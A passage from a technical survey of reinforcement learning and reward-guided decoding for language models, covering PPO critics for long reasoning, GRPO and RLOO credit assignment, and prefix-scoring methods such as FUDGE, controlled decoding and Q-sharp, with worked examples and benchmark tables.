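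The survey also cautions that when a program feeds a prefix back in, the model recomputes its internal state, which may differ slightly from its state when it first generated the text. The averages are therefore unbiased for the restarted model, and the survey recommends measuring how much repeated restarts differ.

### Repairing the critic for long responses

Other researchers kept the critic and tried to train it better. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, applied ordinary PPO to models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. Yuan, Yue and colleagues traced the problem to two practices carried over from earlier work.

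One was to start the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it gives low scores to early, incomplete prefixes. The critic's values then rise along the response whichever tokens the policy picks. This makes every TD error too high, and the sum of these errors is most inflated for the earliest tokens. Yuan and colleagues blame this for the shrinking responses. Their remedy, value pretraining, is to freeze the policy and train the critic on the rewards of the policy's responses until the critic predicts them well, before starting PPO.

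The other habit was to use λ = 0.95 when computing the critic's training targets. The final reward then has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, in the target for a prefix 100 tokens earlier, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy. With both habits changed, the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

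They justify the two settings with a proof that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the value V(s_t) that GAE subtracts, because it doesn't depend on the token chosen at s_t. When λ is below 1, however, the estimate also contains the critic's values for later prefixes, which do depend on that token. This is why the critic's error at B moved the average from −0.05 to −0.04 in the example above. Pretraining the critic reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

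*VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, also adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where α is a constant. If α were 0.2, a response of 100 tokens would have λ = 0.95 and one of 10,000 tokens would have λ = 0.9995. The TD errors that matter then always cover about a fifth of the response. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, against about 5 for plain PPO. It beat DAPO, a strong method without a critic, by 10 points in fewer training steps.

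This is good evidence that a system with a critic can perform better on long responses, though the critic may not be responsible for all 10 points. VAPO also includes an extra loss, unrelated to prefix values, that trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. And the frozen-policy critic that Chen and colleagues tested at λ = 1 was trained in much the same way as a pretrained critic, yet hardly improved on the problem average. Their model was about 20 times smaller, which may explain the difference.

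### Sharing information between branches

The branches of the tree never rejoin, so a critic can generalize from one response to another only by giving similar predictions for prefixes that the network represents similarly.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to make this sharing explicit without extra continuations. Numca groups together prefixes in which the same numbers have appeared. If several solutions have derived 12 and then 36, Numca merges their branches of the tree by treating them as the same state, and averages their final rewards. On problems with many numbers, Numca's error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group average, but it brought no improvement on science questions.

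Hista is more general. It compares prefixes by the language model's hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes as it reads text. It estimates the value of a prefix as a weighted average of the final rewards of its nearest neighbours among responses to the same prompt. On general mathematics problems with a 3B model, this reduced the error from 0.208 to 0.145. Averaging the rewards of two real continuations from each prefix gave an error of 0.160, and averaging three gave 0.121. Chen and colleagues prove that Hista is no more biased than the group average, but the proof assumes that similar hidden states tend to lead to the same reward.

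The gains in training were smaller. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 53.6% for a 7B model and from 57.2% to 58.3% for a 14B model. For a newer 1.7B Qwen3 model, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 45.9%, which they attribute to randomness in training and to benchmarks that differ from the training data. At least for this kind of training, cutting the value error by nearly a third apparently adds no more than about one point of accuracy.

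Hidden states may already contain an estimate of value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, or probe, to predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. The probe worked about as well when they removed more than 99% of the hidden state's coordinates from its input. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

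They then switched off the top 1% of these neurons in one layer of a 7B model. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0% for the second layer and to 1.2% for the fifth. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. In the second-layer experiment, accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points, so the damage was mostly to reasoning.

Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. The neurons they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those might harm the model whatever they represent. In the third layer, a standard pruning method unrelated to reward also found 1% of neurons whose removal cut accuracy to 48.2%. The main test is further limited as evidence about PPO because it uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it measures whether the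 model can tell easy questions from hard ones. PPO's critics can already do that, but they can't compare two continuations of the same question.

### One advantage for the whole response

If a critic learns little more than the average reward for each prompt, it may be simpler to compute that average directly. Ahmadian and colleagues' leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), published in 2024, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. That advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

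Suppose a group of four responses on the tree has two that start with A and two that start with B. Both A responses get a reward of 0.6, the good B response gets 1 and the bad B response gets 0.

| Response | Exact advantage, first token | Exact advantage, second token | RLOO, every token | GRPO, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any ending | +0.05 | 0 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| B, good ending | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +1.26 |
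| B, bad ending | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.73 | −1.54 |

In the good B response, RLOO and GRPO reward the choice of B as strongly as the good ending that followed it, and in the bad B response they penalise both. The exact advantages instead put nearly all the credit and blame on the second token.

Despite this, the two kinds of advantage give the same gradient on average. Take any weight R − b, where R is the final reward and b doesn't depend on the response. Averaged over everything the policy might write after choosing y_t at prefix s_t, the reward R equals Q(s_t, y_t), so the average weight is Q(s_t, y_t) − b. Replacing b with V(s_t) turns this into the advantage. The replacement changes the weight by an amount that depends only on the prefix, and Shen and colleagues show that such an amount has no effect on the expected gradient, because

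Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The result is exact for RLOO, provided the responses come from the current policy and no clipping applies. It is not exact for GRPO, which includes a response's own reward in the average. This shrinks the expected gradient, to 3/4 of its size for a group of four. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail.

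Exact advantages and response-level weights give the same average gradient, but the noise is very different. With exact advantages, every sampled response gives a gradient of −0.025 with respect to B's logit at the first step. There is no noise in this case because A and B are equally likely. With a response-level weight of R − 0.55, a response that starts with A gives −0.025, a good B response gives +0.225 and a bad one gives −0.275. The average is still −0.025, but the standard deviation is 0.177, about seven times the size of the average gradient. Averaging around 50 responses brings the noise down to the size of the gradient.

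At the second token, the methods differ little. For the logit of the good ending, the response-level weights give 0.225 or 0.275, and the exact advantages always give 0.25. The noise in a token's credit comes from the random sampling of the tokens after it, so it is greatest for early tokens, and long responses have many of them.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this noise, and a method without a critic can use the memory and computation it saves to do so. To beat that alternative, a critic's prefix values must be accurate enough to justify the memory and computation they require. The critics that Kazemnejad et al. and Chen et al. measured often weren't accurate enough, which would explain why GRPO has matched PPO so often.

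### The degeneracy objection

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that the token-level MDP is hardly a sequential problem. They point to two features of how researchers train reasoning models. First, the state contains only the prompt and the model's earlier actions, so the environment never adds anything new. Second, the reward comes only at the end, and GRPO gives every token an equal share of the credit. They conclude that writing tokens just assembles one large action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

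Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the KL penalty because other researchers found it had little effect, and they assume that the policy has not moved far enough for clipping to apply. Since the advantage is the same for every token in a response, they move it outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 and 1, maximizing the remaining objective raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model samples responses, a program sorts them into right and wrong, and the model trains on the labelled results before sampling again.

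Their experiments gave right and wrong responses equal weight and needed no advantage estimates. On GSM8K, DeepSeekMath 7B scored 83.7% with this method, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.9% with PPO. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5%, 92.1% and 91.8%, in the same order. The scores differed more in other tests. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, a 1.5B model scored 65.9% with filtered fine-tuning and 71.4% with GRPO. A 3B Llama model trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH problems scored 49.4% with filtered fine-tuning and 34.0% with GRPO, which was lower than the untrained model's 40.8%. These wider gaps suggest that the weights matter in some settings.

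The claim about bandits is right about the objective, because both views have the same best policy. But the equal split of credit is part of GRPO, and the MDP doesn't require it. On the tree, B is worth 0.5 before the second token and 1 or 0 after it, whether or not the training algorithm uses those values. VinePPO has the same states, transitions and final reward as GRPO, but it gives different tokens different credit, and it learned more from the same number of training responses.

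Part of the dispute is over terminology. Supervised fine-tuning normally means copying a fixed set of good examples. A method that keeps sampling from the current policy and makes its failures less likely is a policy-gradient method with particular weights, so it unsurprisingly behaves like GRPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues derive a similar equivalence, showing that training a model on its own correct responses follows the same gradient as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They draw the opposite conclusion, that such training lacks precise credit assignment, and report that a method of this kind overfitted in their experiments.

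The comparison with PPO can't settle the matter either. If PPO's critic mostly predicts the average reward for each prompt, PPO should score about the same as GRPO, and it did. Samineni and colleagues have shown that training without prefix values can work well on fairly easy mathematics. To show that prefix values are useless, they would need to test accurate ones, such as VinePPO's.

They also infer that this sort of training mainly refines abilities the base model already has. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the equivalence, because every policy-gradient method learns by reweighting what its policy samples, including the ones that learn video games from random play.

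Finally, Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO encourages longer wrong answers because it divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. This offers another explanation for why models trained with GRPO tend to write longer responses, which DeepSeek took as a sign of deeper reasoning. On Countdown, incorrect responses became much longer during training, while correct ones grew only slightly.

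Some of the growth therefore comes from the division by length rather than from better reasoning or the definition of the state. *VAPO* uses the same token-level MDP but weights every token in a batch equally, so a long wrong answer is penalized as much per token as a short one.

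## Prefix scoring in controlled decoding

Engineers usually discard the critic when training ends, but a network that predicts the value of a prefix can also steer a finished model's output without changing the model's weights. At each step, the language model proposes next tokens, the value network rates the resulting prefixes, and a program shifts probability towards the tokens with better ratings. A value network used this way is called a prefix scorer. Training one usually takes much less compute than training the language model, and engineers can use one frozen model for several goals by switching scorers.

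### Forecasting from the prefix

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a model to write text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. They started from Bayes' rule. If s is the current prefix, z a candidate token and a the attribute, then

P(z | s, a) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · P(a | sz).

The language model supplies π_ref and a small classifier supplies P(a | sz). To train the classifier, Yang and Klein took finished texts with yes-or-no labels and gave every prefix the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict how the text will turn out. In one test, the system had to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", so the rhyme fell in the right place.

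The verse test used the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. A rule-based program checked whether the model's second line had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never managed all three unaided, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, mostly because the program rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.)

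A second test, in which models generated text on a given topic, shows more directly what the forecast adds. One baseline simply raised the probability of a list of topic words at every step. Human judges found 49% of its texts on topic and rated their fluency 2.5 out of 5. In the same comparison, they found 75% of FUDGE's texts on topic and rated their fluency 4.2.

If the reward is 1 for having the attribute and 0 for lacking it, P(a | s) equals V_ref(s), provided the labelled texts come from the reference model. For the attribute "avoids the bad ending" on the two-step tree, the classifier should return 1 at A and 0.5 at B, so the formula picks B a third of the time. This is the exact answer, which a filter on the second token did not give. In practice the classifier makes errors, and Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so they couldn't guarantee the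 attribute.

### The controlled decoding rule

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended prefix scoring to any numerical reward and tied it to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. At each prefix s, they choose the next-token distribution π that maximises

J(s; π) = λ [ Σ_z π(z | s) V_ref(sz) − V_ref(s) ] − KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) ).

The term in square brackets is the expected gain in value from letting π choose one token, after which the reference model writes the rest. The constant λ sets how much that gain counts against the KL penalty, and it equals 1/β in the notation of the earlier sections. Their theorem gives the unique maximum:

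π(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(λ V_ref(sz)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is the same rearrangement that solved the soft Bellman recursion one token at a time.

The paper uses V* for V_ref, the expected reward when the reference model completes the prefix. In reinforcement learning, V* normally means the value under the best policy.

### Two ways to train the scorer

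The simpler method, which Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE, samples responses from the reference model and scores each finished response y with the reward R(x, y). It then minimises

½ Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − R(x, y) )²,

where V_θ is the scorer. On the tree, prefix B appears in the data with a reward of 1 about half the time and 0 the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.5, which is V_ref(B). Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the gradient of the loss one would get by regressing on V_ref directly. The result depends on who wrote the responses. If a different model had written them, the averages would be that model's values.

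Their own method, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with a Bellman target. At an unfinished prefix the target is

v_t = Σ_z π_ref(z | s_t) V_θ(s_t z),

and at the end of a response it is the reward. During each update the training program treats v_t as a fixed number, even though it comes from the scorer itself. At the prompt of the example tree, the target is 0.5 · V_θ(A) + 0.5 · V_θ(B).

This sum can be computed because the dynamics are known exactly. Ordinary Q-learning has to update on the one outcome that occurred, but here a program can construct the next prefix for every token in the vocabulary, and the reference model gives each token's probability, so the target is an exact average with no sampling noise from the next token. Averaging this way also allows training on text from any source, because the text only determines which prefixes the scorer is trained on.

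CD-Q requires the reference model's probability and the scorer's value for every possible next token at each training prefix. If the scorer had to read each extended prefix separately, a vocabulary of 50,000 would mean 50,000 evaluations per position. A scorer with one output per vocabulary token gives all the values in a single pass. CD-Q's targets also contain the scorer's errors. Early in training, V_θ(A) and V_θ(B) are nearly meaningless, and the prompt's target is no better until accurate values have propagated back from the ends of the responses. CD-FUDGE's targets are right on average, but they vary with whatever the model happened to write after the prefix. Generalised advantage estimation uses a separate parameter, also called λ, to control the same trade-off between bias and variance.

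### Tokenwise and blockwise decoding

Tokenwise decoding applies the theorem directly, using a trained scorer V_θ. It adds λV_θ(sz) to the logit of each candidate token z and samples from the resulting distribution.

Prefix scoring can be slow. If a scorer reprocesses the whole text for each of 20 candidates at every step of a 100-token response, it processes about 100,000 tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) cuts this to about 2,000 with a left-to-right scorer that stores its internal states and so processes only one new token per candidate. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead gave their scorer one output per vocabulary token. Average generation time on a summarisation task fell from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. The problem is smaller when there are few candidates. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026)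 applies the same exponential rule to a recommender system that generates each item as a short sequence of codes. A fixed codebook limits the choices at every step, and the reward is the item's business value.

As an alternative, Mudgal and colleagues propose blockwise decoding, a stepwise version of best-of-K. Ordinary best-of-K samples K complete responses, scores them with the reward model and returns the best. Blockwise decoding samples K continuations of M tokens from the reference model, keeps the one whose resulting prefix has the highest V_θ, and repeats from there until a response ends. A user can start reading after the first M tokens, whereas best-of-K must finish every response before choosing one.

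Choosing after each block also takes fewer samples than choosing once among complete responses. The KL divergence of best-of-K from the reference model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, and for blockwise decoding Mudgal and colleagues multiply this bound by the number of blocks. The bound is 2.93 nats for K = 50, and 0.96 nats per block for K = 6, or 2.88 for a response of three blocks. Six samples per block can therefore move the model about as far from the reference as 50 complete responses, while generating roughly as much text as six complete responses.

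The scorer determines whether the model moves in the right direction. On the tree, best-of-2 over complete responses gives an expected reward of 0.738 at a KL divergence of 0.158 nats. Blockwise decoding with K = 2, one token per block and perfect reference values gives only 0.638, at a slightly higher divergence of 0.164. It discards B whenever A is the other candidate, because V_ref is lower at B, so it rarely reaches the point where it could select the good ending.

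### The experiments on PaLM 2

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model. They initialised the scorers from the same model. They compared controlled decoding with several methods, including PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each method, they plotted the improvement against the KL divergence from the base model.

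The first reward was the length of a reply in a Reddit conversation, chosen because it is easy to measure and free of noise. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. Tokenwise decoding with either scorer also did better than PPO and DPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did worse than blockwise CD-Q, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its noisier predictions are the cause. Noise hurts blockwise decoding more than tokenwise sampling because choosing the highest of K scores tends to select overestimates.

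The second reward came from a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results by comparing them with the base model's replies. Tokenwise decoding gained little. Blockwise decoding gained a lot and clearly beat PPO, but it didn't match best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat another preference-training method but again fell short of best-of-K.

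A test on 1,500 pairs of finished responses suggests one reason. Mudgal and colleagues used the scorers to predict which response in each pair people had preferred.

| Model | Accuracy, test pairs | Accuracy, training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.709 | 0.804 |
| CD-Q | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.629 | 0.632 |

Once a response is complete, there is nothing left to predict, so a perfect scorer would agree with the reward model exactly. These scorers lost over a third of the reward model's margin above the chance accuracy of 0.5. Best-of-K avoids this loss because it ranks candidates with the reward model itself. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the scorers' low accuracy to noisy training data. The table doesn't show how well the scorers did on unfinished text, where the task is harder.

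Larger blocks also gave a better trade-off, at least up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. That fits both explanations, since larger blocks mean fewer decisions based on an inaccurate scorer and fewer based on what the reference model would do next.

The results on flexibility were stronger. Replies chosen for helpfulness and harmlessness tended to be longer, and subtracting a length score during decoding removed the extra length but lowered quality somewhat. PPO or DPO would need a new training run for each such combination of scores. Mudgal and colleagues also used the CD-Q scorers with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining them, and blockwise decoding performed about as well as best-of-K on the new models. In theory a scorer is valid only for the reference model whose completions it learned to predict, so the two models' completions must have been similar enough in the ways that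 affect the reward. The scorers also worked with a DPO model, which at a KL divergence of about 5 nats did as well with K = 8 as the base model did with K = 32.

Blockwise CD-Q still outperformed DPO on length when best-of-K gave DPO the same sampling budget, for K = 4, 8 and 16. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K performed equally well when both were applied to a DPO model at K = 4.

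### How far the rule is from the optimum

The paper's abstract describes controlled decoding as "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective". This is true of the objective J, which covers one token at a time, but not of the usual objective, which is the expected reward of a whole response minus the KL penalty. Mudgal and colleagues call their tokenwise formulation "more restrictive" than the sequence-level one, but they don't measure the difference.

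The tree shows that the error comes from valuing B as though steering stopped after the first token. At λ = 4, A gets a weight of exp(4 · 0.6) = 11.02 and B gets exp(4 · 0.5) = 7.39, so the rule picks B with probability 0.401. The optimal probability is 0.716. If the reference model wrote the second token, 0.401 would be right. It would score 0.555 on reward minus the KL penalty, while a probability of 0.716 would score only 0.504. But the steered policy writes the second token too, and after B it reaches the good ending 98.2% of the time.

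Over the whole response, the rule scores 0.688. The reference model scores 0.55 and the optimum is 0.741, so the rule captures about 72% of the possible improvement. The shortfall grows with λ:

| λ | Probability of B | Expected reward | Reward minus KL cost | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.662 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 0.753 | 0.688 | 0.741 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.931 |

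The loss is negligible when steering is weak, because the steered policy stays close to the reference model and V_ref is nearly right. Strong steering lowers the expected reward itself. In the limit, the rule always picks A and earns 0.6, while the optimal policy earns 1.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same kind of failure on a similar tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model reaches a reward of 1 only 5% of the time, so its average reward there is 0.05. As the KL penalty approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left and gets 0.1, although the optimal policy goes right and gets 1.

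They add that controlled decoding can also have a higher KL divergence than the optimal policy, log(1/p_L) compared with log(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the reference model's probabilities of going left and right. But their formula for the optimal policy omits the choice that policy makes after going right, which adds log 20, or about 3 nats. Controlled decoding therefore has the higher divergence only if the reference model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

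No amount of training data would remove the error. Zhang notes that the final reward of a sampled response estimates the ordinary value under the policy that generated it, which can't in general replace the optimal regularised target. CD-Q's targets average over the reference model's tokens, so they also lead to V_ref. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) refines the value function in rounds. On the tree, re-estimating the values once under the steered policy raises B from 0.5 to 0.982, above A. Other methods, including Q♯ and *PITA* (2025), learn the soft value directly.

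FUDGE's original formula doesn't have this flaw, although CD-FUDGE borrows its name. One reward Mudgal and colleagues suggest is the log of the probability that a response is safe. Suppose that probability is 1 for everything except the bad ending, where it is 0.01, and take λ = 1. FUDGE averages the probabilities after B, gets 0.505, and picks B with probability 0.336. This is the KL optimum, because exp(R) is the probability of being safe. Controlled decoding averages the logs and then exponentiates, which gives B a weight of 0.1 and a probability of 0.091. One unlikely but very bad ending can therefore make controlled decoding avoid a whole branch, even if a later step would have steered away from that ending.

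### When the error matters

A is attractive on the tree because it earns partial credit. With rewards of only 0 and 1, V_ref and V_soft always put tokens in the same order. If the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability p, then

exp(V_soft/β) = 1 + p (exp(1/β) − 1),

which rises with p. The weights still differ. At β = 0.1, compare a token with a 50% success rate and one with 25%. The optimal rule multiplies the better token's relative probability by 2, and controlled decoding multiplies it by 12. Between success rates of 1% and 0.1%, the optimal factor is 9.6 and controlled decoding's is 1.09. It pushes too hard where the model is already doing fairly well and hardly at all where success is rare.

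This may explain a pattern in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of controlled decoding with their own soft-value method. They tested both on mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Model and test | Base accuracy | Controlled decoding | Soft value | KL, controlled decoding | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
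| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracies are close, but controlled decoding moved two to three times as far from the base model. Zhou and colleagues' method also collects data from the steered policy and uses a different training loss, so the choice of value may not account for the whole difference.

In another test, the two methods did equally well. A prompt lists the edges of a star-shaped graph, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. After ordinary pretraining, the model picks the first step at random and then follows that path to its end. REINFORCE, DPO and a variant of DPO all failed to correct this, but both kinds of prefix scoring brought accuracy close to 100%. The graph suits V_ref unusually well because the reference model just follows the path after the first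 step. Its completions from a given first step therefore either all succeed or all fail, so the reference and soft values are equal.

Rashid and colleagues (2025) instead score each prefix by its best possible completion. In their example, the best response has a reward of 6, but the reference model is equally likely to continue its prefix into a response with a reward of −6. The prefix therefore has a value of 0 under the reference model and ranks below one that always leads to a reward of 4. They conclude that a value function shouldn't depend on the reference model at all.

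This works well on the tree. The scores are 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so at λ = 4 B gets a probability of 0.832, and the result is 0.732, close to the optimum. But suppose the good ending after B had a reference probability of one in a thousand. B would still score 1, and the policy would still choose it 83% of the time. After B, the KL penalty would limit the probability of reaching the good ending to about 5%. The expected reward would be 0.14, less than half the reference model's. With a KL penalty, the value of a prefix therefore has to reflect how unlikely its good completions are under the reference model.

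### Reward models trained on finished responses

ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) avoids the effort of training a prefix scorer by applying an ordinary reward model to prefixes. This is possible because a reward model returns a number for any text, finished or not. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2024) shows that nothing in the reward model's training justifies using its scores for prefixes.

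Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred y_w to y_l. The Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)),

falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Only finished responses appear in it. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still give every prefix any score whatever. In the extreme case it gives every prefix a score of zero, and decoding is unguided until the last token.

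The theorem shows that training permits arbitrary scores for prefixes, but a real network's scores are unlikely to be arbitrary, because it processes prefixes much as it does finished text. Errors in these scores are also harmful only when they differ between candidates. The reward models that caused errors in PPO's critics gave low scores to all early prefixes, but the candidates at any one step have the same length, so a shared penalty cancels when the program compares them.

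In PARGS, Rashid and colleagues train on prefixes directly by cutting both responses in a pair to the same length and assuming that the preferred response has the better prefix. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often responses with one prefix beat responses with the other. On the tree, A's responses beat the bad B response and lose to the good one, so A and B would get equal scores if the pairs came from the reference model and annotators always chose the higher reward. A has the higher value under V_ref and B under V_soft, so PARGS estimates neither. The 2025 paper acknowledges this weakness with an example in which the prefix of the best response loses two of three comparisons because most of its continuations in the dataset are bad.

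In the tests, a separate reward model scored 100 outputs per method. GPT-2 Large generated the summaries and Llama 2 7B generated the dialogue, and both are now old models.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled decoding, tokenwise | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 |

The standard errors are around 0.2 to 0.3 for summaries and 0.2 for dialogue, so the guided methods are hard to tell apart on dialogue. On summaries, ARGS clearly beat controlled decoding, although only controlled decoding's prefix scores have theoretical support. A sound target is evidently not enough if the scorer learns it poorly. Best-of-10, which never scores a prefix, was far ahead on dialogue, as best-of-K had been for Mudgal and colleagues. But it requires generating nine extra responses, whereas scoring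 ten candidates per token added only 47% to the computation with a reward model about 20 times smaller than Llama 2 7B.

### Choosing between models

A prefix value can also determine which model writes the next token. *COLLAB* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool of models that other developers have tuned for different purposes, such as a chat model and a chemistry expert. It uses the same token-level MDP with a new target reward. At each token, it uses an estimated Q-function for that reward to choose which model's proposal to accept, without retraining any of the models.

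Suppose a second model on the tree reaches the good ending 90% of the time after B. B is then worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the program should pick B and let the second model continue. Steering a single model can only reweight what that model already tends to write, whereas a pool of models can include one that handles the next part better.

Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best previous decoding method. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the output as good or better in up to 71.89% of comparisons. Their theoretical bound on the loss depends on how far the target reward differs from the reward of the best-suited model in the pool, so the method helps little if no model suits the task. As before, the value estimates depend on which model is expected to write the rest of the response. If they are calculated as though one model will finish alone, they leave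 out any later switch to a better one, just as V_ref leaves out later steering.

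## Decoding with the soft value and with imperfect scorers

Controlled decoding steers with V_ref, but the optimal decoder needs V_soft. Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ ("Q-sharp") learns V_soft using only supervised learning on completions by the reference model. Any learned scorer still makes errors, and small errors can add up to a large one over a long response.

### Learning the distribution of rewards

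The soft value of a prefix is β log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the final reward when the reference model finishes the response. It depends on the prefix only through the probability of each possible reward. Q♯ trains a network to predict those probabilities and calculates the soft value from them.

On the two-step tree, the network should predict a reward of 0.6 with certainty at A, and rewards of 0 and 1 with equal probability at B. This prediction gives B a soft value of 0.831 at β = 0.25 and 0.620 at β = 1, so a user can change β without retraining the network.

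When answers are simply right or wrong, the distribution reduces to the probability p of a right answer. The network learns it as an ordinary classification problem, with the loss

−R log p̂ − (1 − R) log(1 − p̂),

where p̂ is the prediction. For graded rewards, the network can predict the probability of each of several reward ranges.

The conversion to a soft value relies on deterministic transitions. If a coin toss outside the model's control decided the ending after B, the reward would still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but no policy could influence it, so B's soft value would be 0.5 instead of 0.831. The distribution of rewards is the same in both cases. It is enough to compute the soft value in text generation because all the randomness there comes from the model's own choices.

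The training targets are rewards of responses that a frozen model completed, so they also stay fixed during training, unlike the targets for PPO's critic and for CD-Q.

A scorer trained only on the reference model's responses may be unreliable on the prefixes that a steered model writes. Q♯ deals with this by collecting data in rounds:

1. The current scorer steers the reference model up to a randomly chosen position.
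2. The reference model finishes the response without steering.
3. A program scores the response and labels every prefix from the switch onwards with its reward.
4. The network trains on these examples together with those from earlier rounds.

The steered opening supplies relevant prefixes, and the unsteered ending keeps their labels correct. Zhou and colleagues adapted the idea from DAgger, an algorithm that trains a policy to imitate an expert.

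The average gap between Q♯'s policies and the optimum provably shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. The proof assumes deterministic transitions and a family of networks that can represent the true reward distribution. It doesn't need the stronger assumptions usually required for methods whose training targets depend on their own estimates. But it covers a version of Q♯ that inserts one uniformly random token at the switch, and the bound is proportional to the vocabulary size. For right-or-wrong answers, the bound also grows as 1/p at prefixes where the probability of success, p, is small. The bound therefore gives no useful estimate of how much data a real model needs.

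### Results in mathematics

In the mathematics experiments, the scorer started as a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, and β was 0.1. Zhou and colleagues collected 16 solutions per training question, dropped questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong, and trained for two rounds. During decoding, the scorer rated only the reference model's 20 most likely tokens, which gave results similar to rating the whole vocabulary. A modified attention mask let it rate all 20 in one pass.

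This was the scorer in the comparison with controlled decoding on 8B models. The same small network could also guide much larger models on MATH, as could a 3B version:

| Reference model | Scorer | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 45.6% | 55.6% | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1B | 46.4% | 55.5% | 3.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3B | 46.7% | 55.3% | 5.15 |
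| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 60.6% | 69.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1B | 63.1% | 72.5% | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3B | 64.1% | 72.7% | 4.99 |

The MATH test has 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The improvement for Llama 3 70B is too small to distinguish from noise, but the improvement for Llama 3.1 70B is more convincing because it appears with both scorers and both ways of answering.

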